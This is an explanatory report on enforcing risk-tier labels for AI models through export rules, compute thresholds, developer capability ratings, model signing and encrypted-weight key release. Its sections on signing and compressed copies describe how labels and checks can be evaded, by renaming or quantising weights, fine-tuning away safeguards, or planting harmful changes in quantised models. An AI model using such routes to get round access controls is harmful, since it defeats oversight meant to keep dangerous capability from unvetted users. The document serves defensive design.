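# Enforcement of risk-tier labels on AI models at the point of access or export

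## Labels, checkpoints and the ways a model reaches a user

Several kinds of classification limit who may have AI models and the specialised chips that run them. Governments assign export-control numbers to products. AI companies grade their own models by how much the models could help someone plan a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Lawmakers classify models by the amount of computation used to train them, and people who publish models attach terms of use. A classification is a risk-tier label if it sorts models or chips by the harm they could enable and restricts access to them or their transfer.

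A label restricts access or export only if a person or piece of software checks it and can block the login, download or shipment. That person or software is the checkpoint. Enforcement depends on whether checkpoints read the labels and act on them.

### Four kinds of label

Export classification is the most formal kind of label. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Each entry on BIS's list of controlled items has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 5D002 for encryption software. Under BIS's *Part 734*, an item that is covered by the regulations but not on the list gets the catch-all designation EAR99. A Biden-era rule would have created an ECCN for model weights, the learned numbers that, with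 a model's code, let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. BIS rescinded that rule in May 2025, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

A capability level is a rating that a developer gives its own model, using a scale it wrote and tests it ran. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and a model that crosses one is supposed to get stronger security and tighter conditions of use. Toh and Jain (2026), who propose their own access scheme in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, call this arrangement fast but note that it lacks independent verification.

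Legal compute thresholds use the size of the training run as a stand-in for danger. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the main threshold regimes and found that all of them attach duties to training and none to running the finished model.

Licence terms are conditions in a model's supply contract, such as a ban on weapons work or resale. They depend on the recipient's promise and the supplier's willingness to go to court. A BIS licence, by contrast, is government permission to make a particular export.

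Not all of these labels specify whom a checkpoint should refuse. Toh and Jain observe that developers' frameworks and compute thresholds set out what a developer must do as capability rises, and have little to do with who downstream may obtain the capability. A "High" label in a model's record describes only the model, so a login system has no basis for refusing anyone until someone writes a second rule linking that level to a class of users. Export rules do name recipients, which is one reason governments use them.

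### The vocabulary of export control

BIS has jurisdiction over nearly everything in the United States, US-origin items wherever they are, and some foreign products that depend on US parts or technology. Such items are "subject to the EAR", but that does not by itself mean that anyone needs a licence. Under BIS's *Part 736*, a person needs one only if the regulations state a requirement.

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on five facts: the item's classification number (ECCN), the country of destination, the end user, the end use, and the exporter's own conduct, such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project. An exporter can therefore get the ECCN right and still break the law because of who the buyer is. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS confirmed that an exporter of advanced chips needs a licence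 if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, even when the buying company is located elsewhere.

An export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, including emailing a controlled file abroad. Sending the item on from one foreign country to another is a reexport. A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or receives either in speech or writing. BIS treats a release inside the United States as an export to that person's country and calls it a deemed export. Under this rule, an engineer in Texas who shows controlled source code to a visiting French colleague has exported it to France.

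For someone with several nationalities, BIS's *Deemed exports* generally goes by the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The deemed export rule does not cover naturalised US citizens, US permanent residents or, according to BIS's licensing guidelines, certain people with protected immigration status. It also excludes object code, the version of a program that a machine executes, as opposed to the source code that programmers write. Lawyers disagree about how these definitions apply to a model used over the internet.

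BIS does not treat sending unclassified software abroad as an export if the software is end-to-end encrypted to an approved standard and nobody deliberately stores it in an arms-embargoed country. But anyone who passes on the means of decryption, knowing that this will release the software without a required authorisation, needs the same authorisation as for the software itself. The legally important moment is therefore when somebody becomes able to read the software, which may be well after the file has moved.

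BIS can also bypass its own list by sending an individual company an is-informed letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for specified transactions. BIS can do this without first holding a public rulemaking.

### How capability reaches a user

There are four main routes, and a different party holds the power to refuse on each.

| Route | What the user gets | Who could refuse | What they can still do afterwards |
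|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Answers from a model on the provider's servers | The developer, or the platform or reseller that serves the model | Monitor, limit, patch or cut off the user |
| Downloaded weights | A working copy of the model | The developer before publication; the download site at each request | Nothing that reaches that copy |
| Shipped chips | The hardware | The exporter, the carrier, customs officers, and BIS where a licence applies | Inspect, if someone can find the chips |
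| Rented chips | Computing time in another party's data centre | The data-centre operator or cloud company | End the rental |

The weights of a hosted model never leave the provider's servers, as the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The provider sees every request and can respond to it. The weights of an open-weight model, by contrast, can be downloaded by the public. With each copy, according to Toh and Jain, the developer gives up monitoring, rate limits, revocation, safety updates and the means to investigate abuse. The new holder can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and pass the result on, possibly without the developer ever knowing.

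A person who has downloaded a large model's weights still needs chips to run it, and a person without weights needs many chips to train one. A licensing rule that BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) in January sets conditions on both shipping and renting out advanced chips. For the chips it covers, an outside testing laboratory must review every shipment to China before it leaves the United States. The company that receives the chips must then act as a checkpoint itself, screening its remote users to keep out unauthorised parties.

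Ansari draws on work by Heim and colleagues, which describes four jobs cloud companies could do: securing equipment, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and enforcing rules by refusing service. These jobs are easiest when a few large customers book long training runs. Requests to a finished model arrive in huge numbers, often from other software, and Ansari notes that nobody has yet worked out how identity checks should work at that scale.

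Users can also combine the routes. If a hosted service refuses a user, that user can download a comparable open-weight model and run it on rented chips, so the refusal only delays them.

### Five steps, and an invented model

Suppose a company in California trains a model called Marram. Its label will have an effect only if people and systems carry out five steps: assign the label, bind it to the model, check it against the recipient, record the decision, and revoke access when the facts change.

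The company's testers find that Marram can discover and exploit flaws in common software, so they assign it the second-highest level on the company's scale. The company decides that only vetted security firms may use it, excluding any on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties for whom exports need a licence. If the testers had stopped a week earlier, Marram might have been released at a lower level, and every system downstream, working correctly, would have enforced the wrong rule.

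Next, the label has to stay attached to the model. The company computes a fingerprint from the contents of the weights file, puts the fingerprint and the level in a signed record, and sets its servers to load only weights that have such a record. Without that precaution, an engineer could copy the weights to a second server under the name "mrm-test", and the login system would find no level for that name and let in anyone with an account.

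When a customer asks for access, the gateway (the software through which every request passes) has to check that customer against the rule. This is hard when the restriction depends on information the gateway doesn't have. If it holds only a billing address, it will admit the Singapore office of a firm whose parent company is on the Entity List. Anthropic had this kind of problem in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered it to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It could not reliably sort its users by nationality and, as Rozenshtein recounts, withdrew both models from everyone.

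The gateway should also record who made each request, which version of Marram they requested, which rule applied, and the decision. BIS already requires US exporters to document their exports. A missing log causes no immediate problem, but six months later the company can't tell an investigator whether a certain firm ever used Marram. It also can't tell whether its check has been failing.

The last step is revocation. If one of the vetted firms is added to the Entity List, the company cancels the firm's credentials, ends its open sessions and tells any reseller to do the same. Export law has similar rules. Nobody may rely on a BIS licence after notice that BIS has revoked it, and if a licence requirement arises after a software sale, the seller needs authorisation to provide the next renewal key. But if the company gave the firm a copy of Marram's weights that runs without an expiring key,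 it cannot revoke access to that copy.

Marram's published documents stay the same in each of these failures. They still show the level, with the sentence about vetted firms beneath it, so a reader outside the company could not tell from them whether the restriction was working.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has a standard for judging this sort of check, set out in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson 1972). Anderson wrote the study for the US Air Force, which wanted to keep files of different secrecy on one computer and share it among people with different clearances. Until then, the usual solution had been to clear every user for the most secret file on the machine or to pay for separate machines. Sharing raised a new worry, that a malicious user with a legitimate account would write programs to get at files beyond his clearance. The provider of a hosted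 model is in much the same position, because it runs one system for many users with different permissions.

Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. It stands between the "subjects" of a system (users and the programs acting for them) and its "objects" (files, devices, other programs). Picture a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object; each cell holds what that subject may do to that object, such as read it, write to it or run it. The monitor looks up every attempt in the table and blocks whatever the table does not allow. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

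- It must always be invoked. If some program can go around it, that program becomes part of the security system and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that the user can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for analysts to examine and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson's example of failure was the HIS 635, a commercial machine of the time, running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could not itself count as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify, and teams hired to break into it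 had succeeded several times.

Smallness may seem less necessary than the other two properties, but Anderson required it because attack by friendly experts can reveal flaws but cannot prove their absence. If such an attack fails, the system's security remains unknown. The US standards agency NIST keeps all three properties in its current catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, but none of the catalogue's baselines includes the control, not even the one for high-impact systems.

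For AI, the requirements become practical questions about each checkpoint. Can a user get the same model from a second platform that does not run the check? Can the applicant change the answer by typing a different country into a form or editing a text field in a downloaded file? Can an auditor read the whole rule, as when the check simply compares an account against a list, or does the decision come from a large statistical model or a busy clerk? Anderson was writing about operating systems, and no customs office will ever fully meet his standard. A checkpoint that falls short may still stop careless people and make evasion harder for others, but it gives no assurance against people determined to get past it, who are the reason for having the labels.

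The reference monitor also relies on positive identification of every user at all times, physical security and protected communications. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) surrounds it with further elements, including a way to represent what each user may do and methods for labelling files properly. Even a flawless gateway would serve Marram to a thief who had a vetted firm's password, or to anyone if the server's record gave the file the wrong level.

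## How a model gets its label

AI developers supply most of the facts behind a label, and often choose the label too. An exporter works out its product's export classification number itself, and a developer grades its model's dangerous capabilities with tests it designed. When a law sets a compute threshold, the model's compute figure comes from the developer's training records.

| Label | Who assigns it | From what evidence | Could a checkpoint read it? |
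|---|---|---|---|
| Export number (ECCN) | The exporter, or BIS if the exporter asks | Technical facts about the item, compared with the control list | Yes, if the exporter passes the code on |
| Legal compute threshold | The developer, by counting; a regulator can dispute the count | Records of the training run | Only by trusting the developer's figure |
| Capability level | The developer | Its own tests and judgement | Only if the developer also writes a rule about users |
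| Licence terms | Whoever publishes or sells the model | None needed; the supplier chooses the terms | It can read the terms, but not whether the recipient will keep them |

Under US export rules, a company may ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for an item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the agency will reply with a number or with the catch-all EAR99. A company that doesn't ask relies on its own reading of the list, which lawyers call self-classification. This works fairly well for chips, because a customs officer or a rival can compare the maker's data sheet with the published limits. But a model's classification can depend on how it was trained, and outsiders rarely have the training records.

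### ECCN 4E091, the export number for model weights

The US government tried once to give model weights their own export control classification number (ECCN). In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created ECCN 4E091 through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS chose weights because developers often document the rest of a model's design publicly, and because copying that design can be much easier than training new weights. Anyone sending covered weights abroad would have needed a licence, whatever the destination or recipient.

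AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), part of an archive of AI policy documents, included an exception for companies headquartered in a list of favoured countries. Those companies could receive covered weights without an individual licence if they kept the weights out of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries and stored them in a facility that met set security standards.

The number applied to closed weights (those the developer had not released to the public) if training had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Law firms summarised the boundary slightly differently. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* has "more than" 10<sup>26</sup>, and Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* has 10<sup>26</sup> "or more", which would matter only for a model trained with exactly 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Later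 training, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), counted towards the total.

A weights file does not show that total. As a rule of thumb, training a standard model takes about six operations per parameter (a learned number) for each token (a fragment of text) it processes. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Doubling the training data to 40 trillion tokens raises the total to 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which puts the model over the threshold without changing the size of its weights file.

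The rule also covered weights produced abroad if the data centre that produced them was itself a controlled item or had controlled chips as a major component. It included fine-tuned versions and quantised ones, whose weights are stored less precisely to make the file smaller. An exporter in Paris would therefore have had to know which chips the model was trained on.

BIS then excluded a good deal of what the threshold caught:

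- Published weights were outside 4E091, however much computation had gone into them.
- A company could train a published model further in private, up to 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 10 per cent of the original training, whichever was higher, and the result stayed outside.
- Closed models weaker than the best published model were outside as well.

Suppose the largest published model in the world took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. It is over the threshold, but it is published, so 4E091 does not apply. A company downloads it and trains it privately for another 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The private training allowance is the higher of 10<sup>25</sup> and 10 per cent of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The company has stayed within the allowance, so it can send the new weights abroad without a 4E091 licence.

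The company then trains its version for another 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This brings its private training to 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than twice the allowance. (The additional training would have exceeded the allowance even if the company had started again from the published model.) The model's total training is now 2.45 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If we measure a model's strength by its training operations, this one is also stronger than any published model, so no exclusion applies and the weights fall under 4E091.

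A month later, an unrelated laboratory publishes a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The company's model is now weaker than the best published one and drops out of 4E091, although its file has not changed. A server using last month's record would refuse a transfer that no longer needed a licence. Wrongly refusing a transfer is safer than wrongly allowing one, but a correct label still needed a date and someone to watch other companies' releases.

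It also needed an agreed measure of strength. In July 2026, when 4E091 was still in the regulations, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its full weights by July 27. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. An exporter who ranked models by that leaderboard might have concluded that a Chinese company was about to free both American models from 4E091. An exporter who ranked them by training operations, or by a broader set of tests, could have concluded the opposite.

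*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the control's threshold at roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time. A threshold above current models still covers the next generation, and a licence requirement can do most good while a company holds the only copy, so the post is too dismissive when it says the control's exclusions make it largely symbolic. The more serious weakness was in how anyone downstream would learn a model's classification. Under the exception for favoured countries, exporters had to tell recipients the ECCN of each item, but the heading of that requirement covered only chips and their related software and technology, not model weights.

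BIS also expected cloud companies to notice when they were helping to train a model that 4E091 would cover. In the text that AGORA reproduces, this was a "red flag" if the customer or its parent company was headquartered outside the favoured countries. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, and if so to apply for any necessary licence or tell the customer to do so. But because the model was not yet finished, the cloud company could only estimate the training compute from the number of chips it had rented out and the expected hours, and a customer who split the run between two providers might have stayed under 10<sup>26</sup> operations at each.

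### What became of the rule

No exporter ever had to comply with the model-weight control. BIS had set a compliance deadline of 15 May 2025. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, the Commerce Department announced in a press release on 13 May that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and planned to rescind it. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* adds that Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

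The May 2025 press release announcing the rule's rescission did not amend the regulation, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations more than a year later, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). The Harvard Law Review gives the date of this announcement as the date of the rescission. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the GAO to determine whether the press release itself counted as a rule under the law that lets Congress review new regulations. Meanwhile, companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Even if a compliance system correctly labeled a file 4E091, it was unsettled whether the system should block it.

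BIS formally rescinded the regulations implementing the AI Diffusion Rule, which it said "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rescission was part of a rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026, mainly to control the renting of AI chips by remote users. That rule was to take effect on publication in the Federal Register, scheduled for 19 November, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

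ECCN 4E091 existed only because of those regulations, so rescinding them should remove it too. Under the new data-centre control, National Law Review lists chips, equipment containing them, and associated software and technology. The list does not include model weights.

### The case for and against compute thresholds

The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is still in force, is a tenth of the one in 4E091. The developer of a model above the EU threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. A Biden executive order, since revoked, set a US reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have had the European label and neither American label.

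Compute thresholds are attractive partly because a regulator can know that a model will cross the line before the model exists. Developers plan and pay for computation before training starts, whereas capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test. The amount of computation can also be calculated from ordinary business records of chips and hours, and a developer can't lower it by choosing easier test questions. BIS had another reason when it drafted the AI Diffusion Rule, which was that more computing power had produced part of the recent progress in AI and leading developers were multiplying the amount they used each year. Few organisations can assemble a cluster large enough to cross the threshold, so the rule would not affect most of the industry.

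Developers need rules on which computation to count. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has a case study on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Much of its computation went into playing the games it then learned from, so a count that left them out would be far lower. Another case study covers auxiliary models, which can help train a main model, for example by writing its training material or grading its answers.

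A more damaging objection is that developers can get the capability without the training computation. Ansari draws on Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to do this. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, or expand a trained model into a larger one. It can also use more computation each time the finished model answers, for instance by having it reason at length or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt.

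That last method adds nothing to the training count. In an example that Ansari offers as an illustration rather than a measurement, a capability that would take 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10<sup>24</sup> in a model that does more computation when it runs. The second model would be well under even the European line, so its training count could greatly understate its capability. Cumulative counting, which BIS used for 4E091, catches some fine-tuning but not this extra computation.

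Users can add capability as well. They can connect a model to a web browser, a code editor and a store of notes, and have it work through a long task in a loop. The weights and the compute label stay the same, but the system can now do things that the developer may never have tested. Compression creates a different gap, because it can let an ordinary computer provide a capability that once needed a data centre, and no cloud company is then in a position to check how it is used.

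Hooker, whom Ansari also cites, goes further and denies that training compute and risk have any stable relationship. Others in his survey, including Pistillo and colleagues, would keep thresholds but add capability tests and monitoring after release. Ansari would use thresholds as a pre-screen, and they can support about that much. Someone deciding which twenty models to test this year could sensibly start with the twenty largest training runs, but a login system that refused users on the same basis would block a huge translation model and let through a smaller model that was good at breaking into networks.

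### Capability levels from developers' own tests

Developers' capability levels are meant to measure the danger directly. OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, where "Critical" is the top level for cyber capability. A model at this level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company named Astra its first model at that level.

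OpenAI then released Astra anyway, with restrictions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI had to decide separately which requests to block and whom to exempt.

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses the categories CB-1, which covers help with known kinds of weapon, and CB-2, which covers help with novel ones. In its *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but accepted that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". So a model can be of real use to dangerous people and still fall below a threshold because of how the developer worded the threshold.

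A platform that resells both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models has no common scale for their risk ratings. "Critical" in OpenAI's cyber category and CB-2 in Anthropic's weapons category refer to different harms, and each company decides what evidence is enough to assign a rating. A reseller that wanted a single rule, such as allowing only vetted customers to use models rated above level three, would have to devise its own conversion between the two systems.

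The evidence behind the ratings is also hard for an outsider to weigh. A developer can set up its tests badly, or miss an ability that a determined user later finds. It also has a reason to prefer a lower rating, since a higher one limits sales. OpenAI's decision on Astra is some evidence that a company will accept limited sales, but one case can't show how often companies have chosen the lower rating instead.

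### One set of weights, two labels

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, and Mythos is for a restricted group. Safeguards such as filters that block requests for attack code can run outside the model, on the provider's servers, so the provider can add or remove them without changing the weights.

The US government treated Fable and Mythos alike in the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw them, but differently afterwards. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. Later that month, Mythos was still available only to approved US institutions, according to National Law Review. If the restriction had depended only on the weights, the government would have had no basis for treating them differently.

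The signed record for the invented Marram model ties a fingerprint of the weights to a risk level. Such a record could not distinguish Fable from Mythos, because a server that loaded either one would compute the same fingerprint and find the same level. To tell them apart, the record would also have to identify the filters in use and the people allowed access. If an engineer switched off a filter for a test, that would create a different deployment, and the old label would no longer be correct.

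The weights still need a separate label, based on what they could do without safeguards. A thief who copies them from a Fable server also has the Mythos weights, without Anthropic's server-side filters. The weights' stricter label should therefore decide how the company stores and transfers the file, while the deployment's label decides who may log in. Export numbers such as 4E091 label only the weights. Both versions would have had the same classification because they would have had the same count of training operations.

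Some safeguards are part of the weights, as when a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests. These are copied with the file, but anyone who can fine-tune the model can remove them. Ansari found that controls outside the model can keep working after fine-tuning if a platform is still running them. The lower-risk label on a version like Fable is therefore accurate only while the provider, or someone it trusts, operates the servers.

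## Tying a label to the model file

A weights file is a long list of numbers, which Google (2025) calls "uninspectable". A person can't tell from opening it which risk tier the developer gave the model. If software is to check the label before loading the model, the developer has to tie the label to the file. The developer can sign a record that pairs the label with the exact contents of the file, so that anyone who checks will notice a change to either. The developer can also encrypt the file and release the key only to machines that meet certain conditions.

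### Hashing, signing and checking

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has a common format for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain how it works in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025). *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, recommends it.

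Suppose Marram, the invented model that only vetted security firms may use, has 500 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes. Its weights then fill a terabyte, and the company has split them into 200 files.

The company first computes a fingerprint, or hash, of every file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives an unrelated one, and nobody has found a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The Coalition advises hashing a large model's files separately, and very large files in pieces, so that several processors can share the work. At a gigabyte per second each, one processor would need about 17 minutes to hash Marram, and twenty would need less than a minute.

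Then the company writes a manifest, which lists each file's name beside its hash. The list includes the small files that the model needs to run, such as its settings and its tokenizer (the part that cuts text into fragments). The company adds the label "level 3 of 4, vetted security firms only".

The company signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and any later edit to the manifest, including to the label, makes the check fail. The signature and manifest go in a separate file, so the weights files don't change.

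Anyone who stole the private key could sign anything in the company's name. Some signers therefore use Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates linked to a person's or program's online account. It also records each signing in a public log that nobody can change without being detected. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for a tool that implements OMS, a company should watch this log for signatures in its name that it did not make.

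Finally, a server about to load Marram checks the signature, recomputes the hashes from the files on its disk and compares them with the manifest. The Coalition wants this done immediately before loading, because someone could alter a file after the download. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the files are the ones the company signed.

The server still needs a rule for acting on the label, such as "do not load a level 3 model on a machine that unvetted customers can reach", and OMS does not supply one.

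### What a valid signature proves

OMS allows self-signed certificates, so anyone can produce a valid signature. A valid signature is useful evidence only if the server checks it against an expected signer. Sigstore's tool requires the user to specify the expected signer or key, because no default would suit everyone.

The Coalition treats everything in a signed record as a claim by an identified party. A claim can concern the file's contents, how the file was made, or any other property, such as a test score. A risk tier would fit in the last category. If the company signs the statement that Marram is level 3, the signature proves that the company made that claim about those exact files, but the tests behind the claim may still have been poor. An outside laboratory could sign its own rating of the same files, and a cautious buyer could apply the stricter rating.

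Signing also helps keep developers from releasing an untested version by mistake. They often keep training a model while testers work on an earlier version. If the testers sign their result against the hashes of the version they tested, the label won't match a later one, and the company will find out before release that the later version is untested. The Coalition recommends signing once when training ends and again at publication, since a dishonest insider could alter the model in between.

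Old labels are harder to deal with. Suppose new tests show that Marram belongs at level 4, and the company signs a new manifest. The old manifest still has a valid signature and still matches the files, so a server that has only the old one will keep treating Marram as level 3. The label needs an expiry date, or the server needs a current list to check.

### Is there a field for the label?

In June 2025 the OMS format had an optional annotations section for custom fields, but Maruseac and colleagues marked support for it as still to come. They also said the group was working with the Coalition to add details such as training data sources and "compliance attributes". Version 1.1.1 of Sigstore's tool, released that October, could sign a model's files, but the ability to sign information from its model card (a standard description of the model) was still planned.

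Even without a special field for the label, a company could put it in a text file next to the weights and sign the whole folder, so that the signature covers the label too. But other companies' software would not be able to identify the right file or interpret "level 3". Some software would not check that file at all, because the format allows users to verify only the parts of a model they are going to load.

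A label could also go in a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into a piece of software. An AI version can cover training data and the models from which a developer built a new one. SPDX, a widely used format, has a risk field called *safetyRiskAssessment*, but its categories are based on the method that EU authorities use for general product safety. According to the field's documentation, they differ from the categories in the EU's AI Act. A company would have to invent a conversion to enter "10<sup>26</sup> operations" or "Critical for cyber" there.

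*SPDX 3.0 AI Package* also makes the risk assessment field optional, although a valid record must give the model's supplier, download location, version, purpose and release time.

A newer draft of the format comes closer to what an exporter needs. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists import and export control classification numbers among the business information that the new version can hold. In January, however, SPDX (2026) described this version as a release candidate for testing and warned that some features might change or disappear before the final release. A standard place for an ECCN would let a company's shipping or download software read the number without a person retyping it.

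Software can already reject a model based on information in a signed record. SLSA's *Software attestations*, guidance from a software supply chain project, gives automated policy checks as the main use for signed statements. The Coalition's example of a local rule is a ban on models in the pickle format, which can run hidden code when someone opens the file. A risk-tier rule could work the same way. But neither the Coalition's paper nor Sigstore's documentation describes a loader with such a rule built in, so a company that wanted one would have to write it and decide which labels to accept.

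*How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a discussion post by the contributor ralphbean on the signing project's GitHub page, sketches how labels might stay with a model as it is passed along. The model goes from its developer to a public download site, then to a company's security team and its production servers. Each party adds its own signed statement to a file that accompanies the model. The production server checks for the statements it requires before the model goes into service. At the time of the post, the download site Hugging Face could not yet add its own signature.

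The receiving company's security team may discard statements it doesn't want. If the risk label is in a separate statement, the team can drop it without invalidating the signature on the weights, and nobody downstream would see that anything was missing. If the developer's signature covers both the weights and the label, removing the label invalidates the signature. The post presents this as an inconvenience, but it is the better arrangement for a risk label.

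### Compressed and fine-tuned copies

Suppose a customer quantises Marram to run it on fewer chips, storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen. This shrinks the weights from a terabyte to about 250 gigabytes. The rounding changes every weights file, so none of the hashes match, but the quantised model may still have nearly all the capabilities that Marram's label was based on.

The company's signature remains valid for the original files but can't be used to verify the compressed ones. A server must either refuse a file that has no label or treat it as harmless. If it treats unlabelled files as harmless, anyone can remove Marram's restriction by compressing the model.

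| What someone does to Marram | Result of the signature check | What a strict server should do |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the whole folder and calls it "mrm-test" | Passes | Apply the level 3 rule |
| Changes the label to level 1 | Fails | Refuse |
| Deletes the signature file | Nothing to check | Refuse |
| Compresses the weights | Fails | Refuse, unless a trusted party has signed a record of the copy's origin |
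| Fine-tunes the weights | Fails | Refuse until someone has tested the new version |

The remedy for compressed copies is to record which files they came from. Whoever compresses Marram signs a new manifest containing the new hashes and a statement that the files were made from the originals, identified by a single hash of the original manifest. The server can then follow the link back and apply level 3 to the copy. The Coalition calls for a new signature after every such change and describes how to chain the signatures together. It also warns that the chain may be incomplete if a supplier offers only a basic signature on its files.

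It makes sense for a compressed copy to inherit its parent's label, because compression adds little or no capability. But fine-tuning can teach a model new skills, and it can also remove safeguards. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites a finding by the UK government's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can do this within minutes. A fine-tuned copy may therefore need a stricter label than its parent, and only new tests can show whether it does.

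Ancestry records also depend on the person who makes the copy. A company can have its own systems write them automatically, but someone who wants to hide a model's origin will leave the record out or name a harmless parent. The new hashes won't reveal the deception. The Coalition answers that users can stop trusting a signer who makes false claims, but by then the model may already be in use.

Compression can also conceal deliberate tampering. Sharif's proposal for an internet standard cites 2025 research on planting harmful changes in quantised models, which reported an 88.7 per cent success rate with models that passed all standard security checks. The proposal covers signatures on both full-precision and quantised weights. A signature on the quantised weights would show who produced them, but not whether the producer had made a harmful change.

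None of this stops someone from running a signed model. The weights are readable with or without the signature, and a user can choose software that does not check it, so the check is not, in Anderson's terms, always invoked. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that tools such as Ollama and LM Studio run quantised models on ordinary computers, outside any cloud company's monitoring. Signing is therefore most useful inside organisations that want to obey the label and need to avoid mistakes. According to the Coalition, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, which lets customers detect a tampered copy but does not let NVIDIA refuse them the genuine one.

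### Encrypted weights and key release

Encryption can make the check unavoidable, because the weights are useless without the key. Suppose a vetted security firm wants to run Marram in its own data centre, and the company is willing but does not want the firm's staff to take the weights. The company can deliver the weights encrypted and keep the key on its own server.

The firm's machines must support confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a program's memory and shuts out the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, from an AI developer, explains that modern server processors can protect an entire virtual machine (a software version of a complete computer) in this way. The key then reaches Marram in five steps:

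1. The firm starts the approved software in a protected virtual machine, with the encrypted weights on an ordinary disk.
2. The hardware hashes the software it has loaded and signs a report of the result, using a key that originates with the chip maker. This is remote attestation. The report also identifies an encryption key that belongs to this protected machine alone.
3. A verifier confirms that the report came from genuine hardware and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.
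4. The company's key server applies its policy. If the firm and the software both qualify, it sends the key to Marram's weights, locked so that only the protected machine can open it.
5. The protected machine decrypts the weights in its own memory and starts answering requests.

The key server can enforce the label at step 4. Under a level 3 rule, it would release the key only for firms on the vetted list. The policy can also cover safeguards if the filters run inside the protected machine. Removing a filter would change the software's hash, so the key server would not release the key. The server could therefore distinguish between two deployments with identical weights, like Fable and Mythos.

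Revocation also improves, though it takes effect with a delay. If the company removes the firm from its list, the key server refuses the next request, but a machine already running the model has the weights in memory and can continue until it restarts. To shorten the delay, the company could design the software to stop unless it received new approval every hour.

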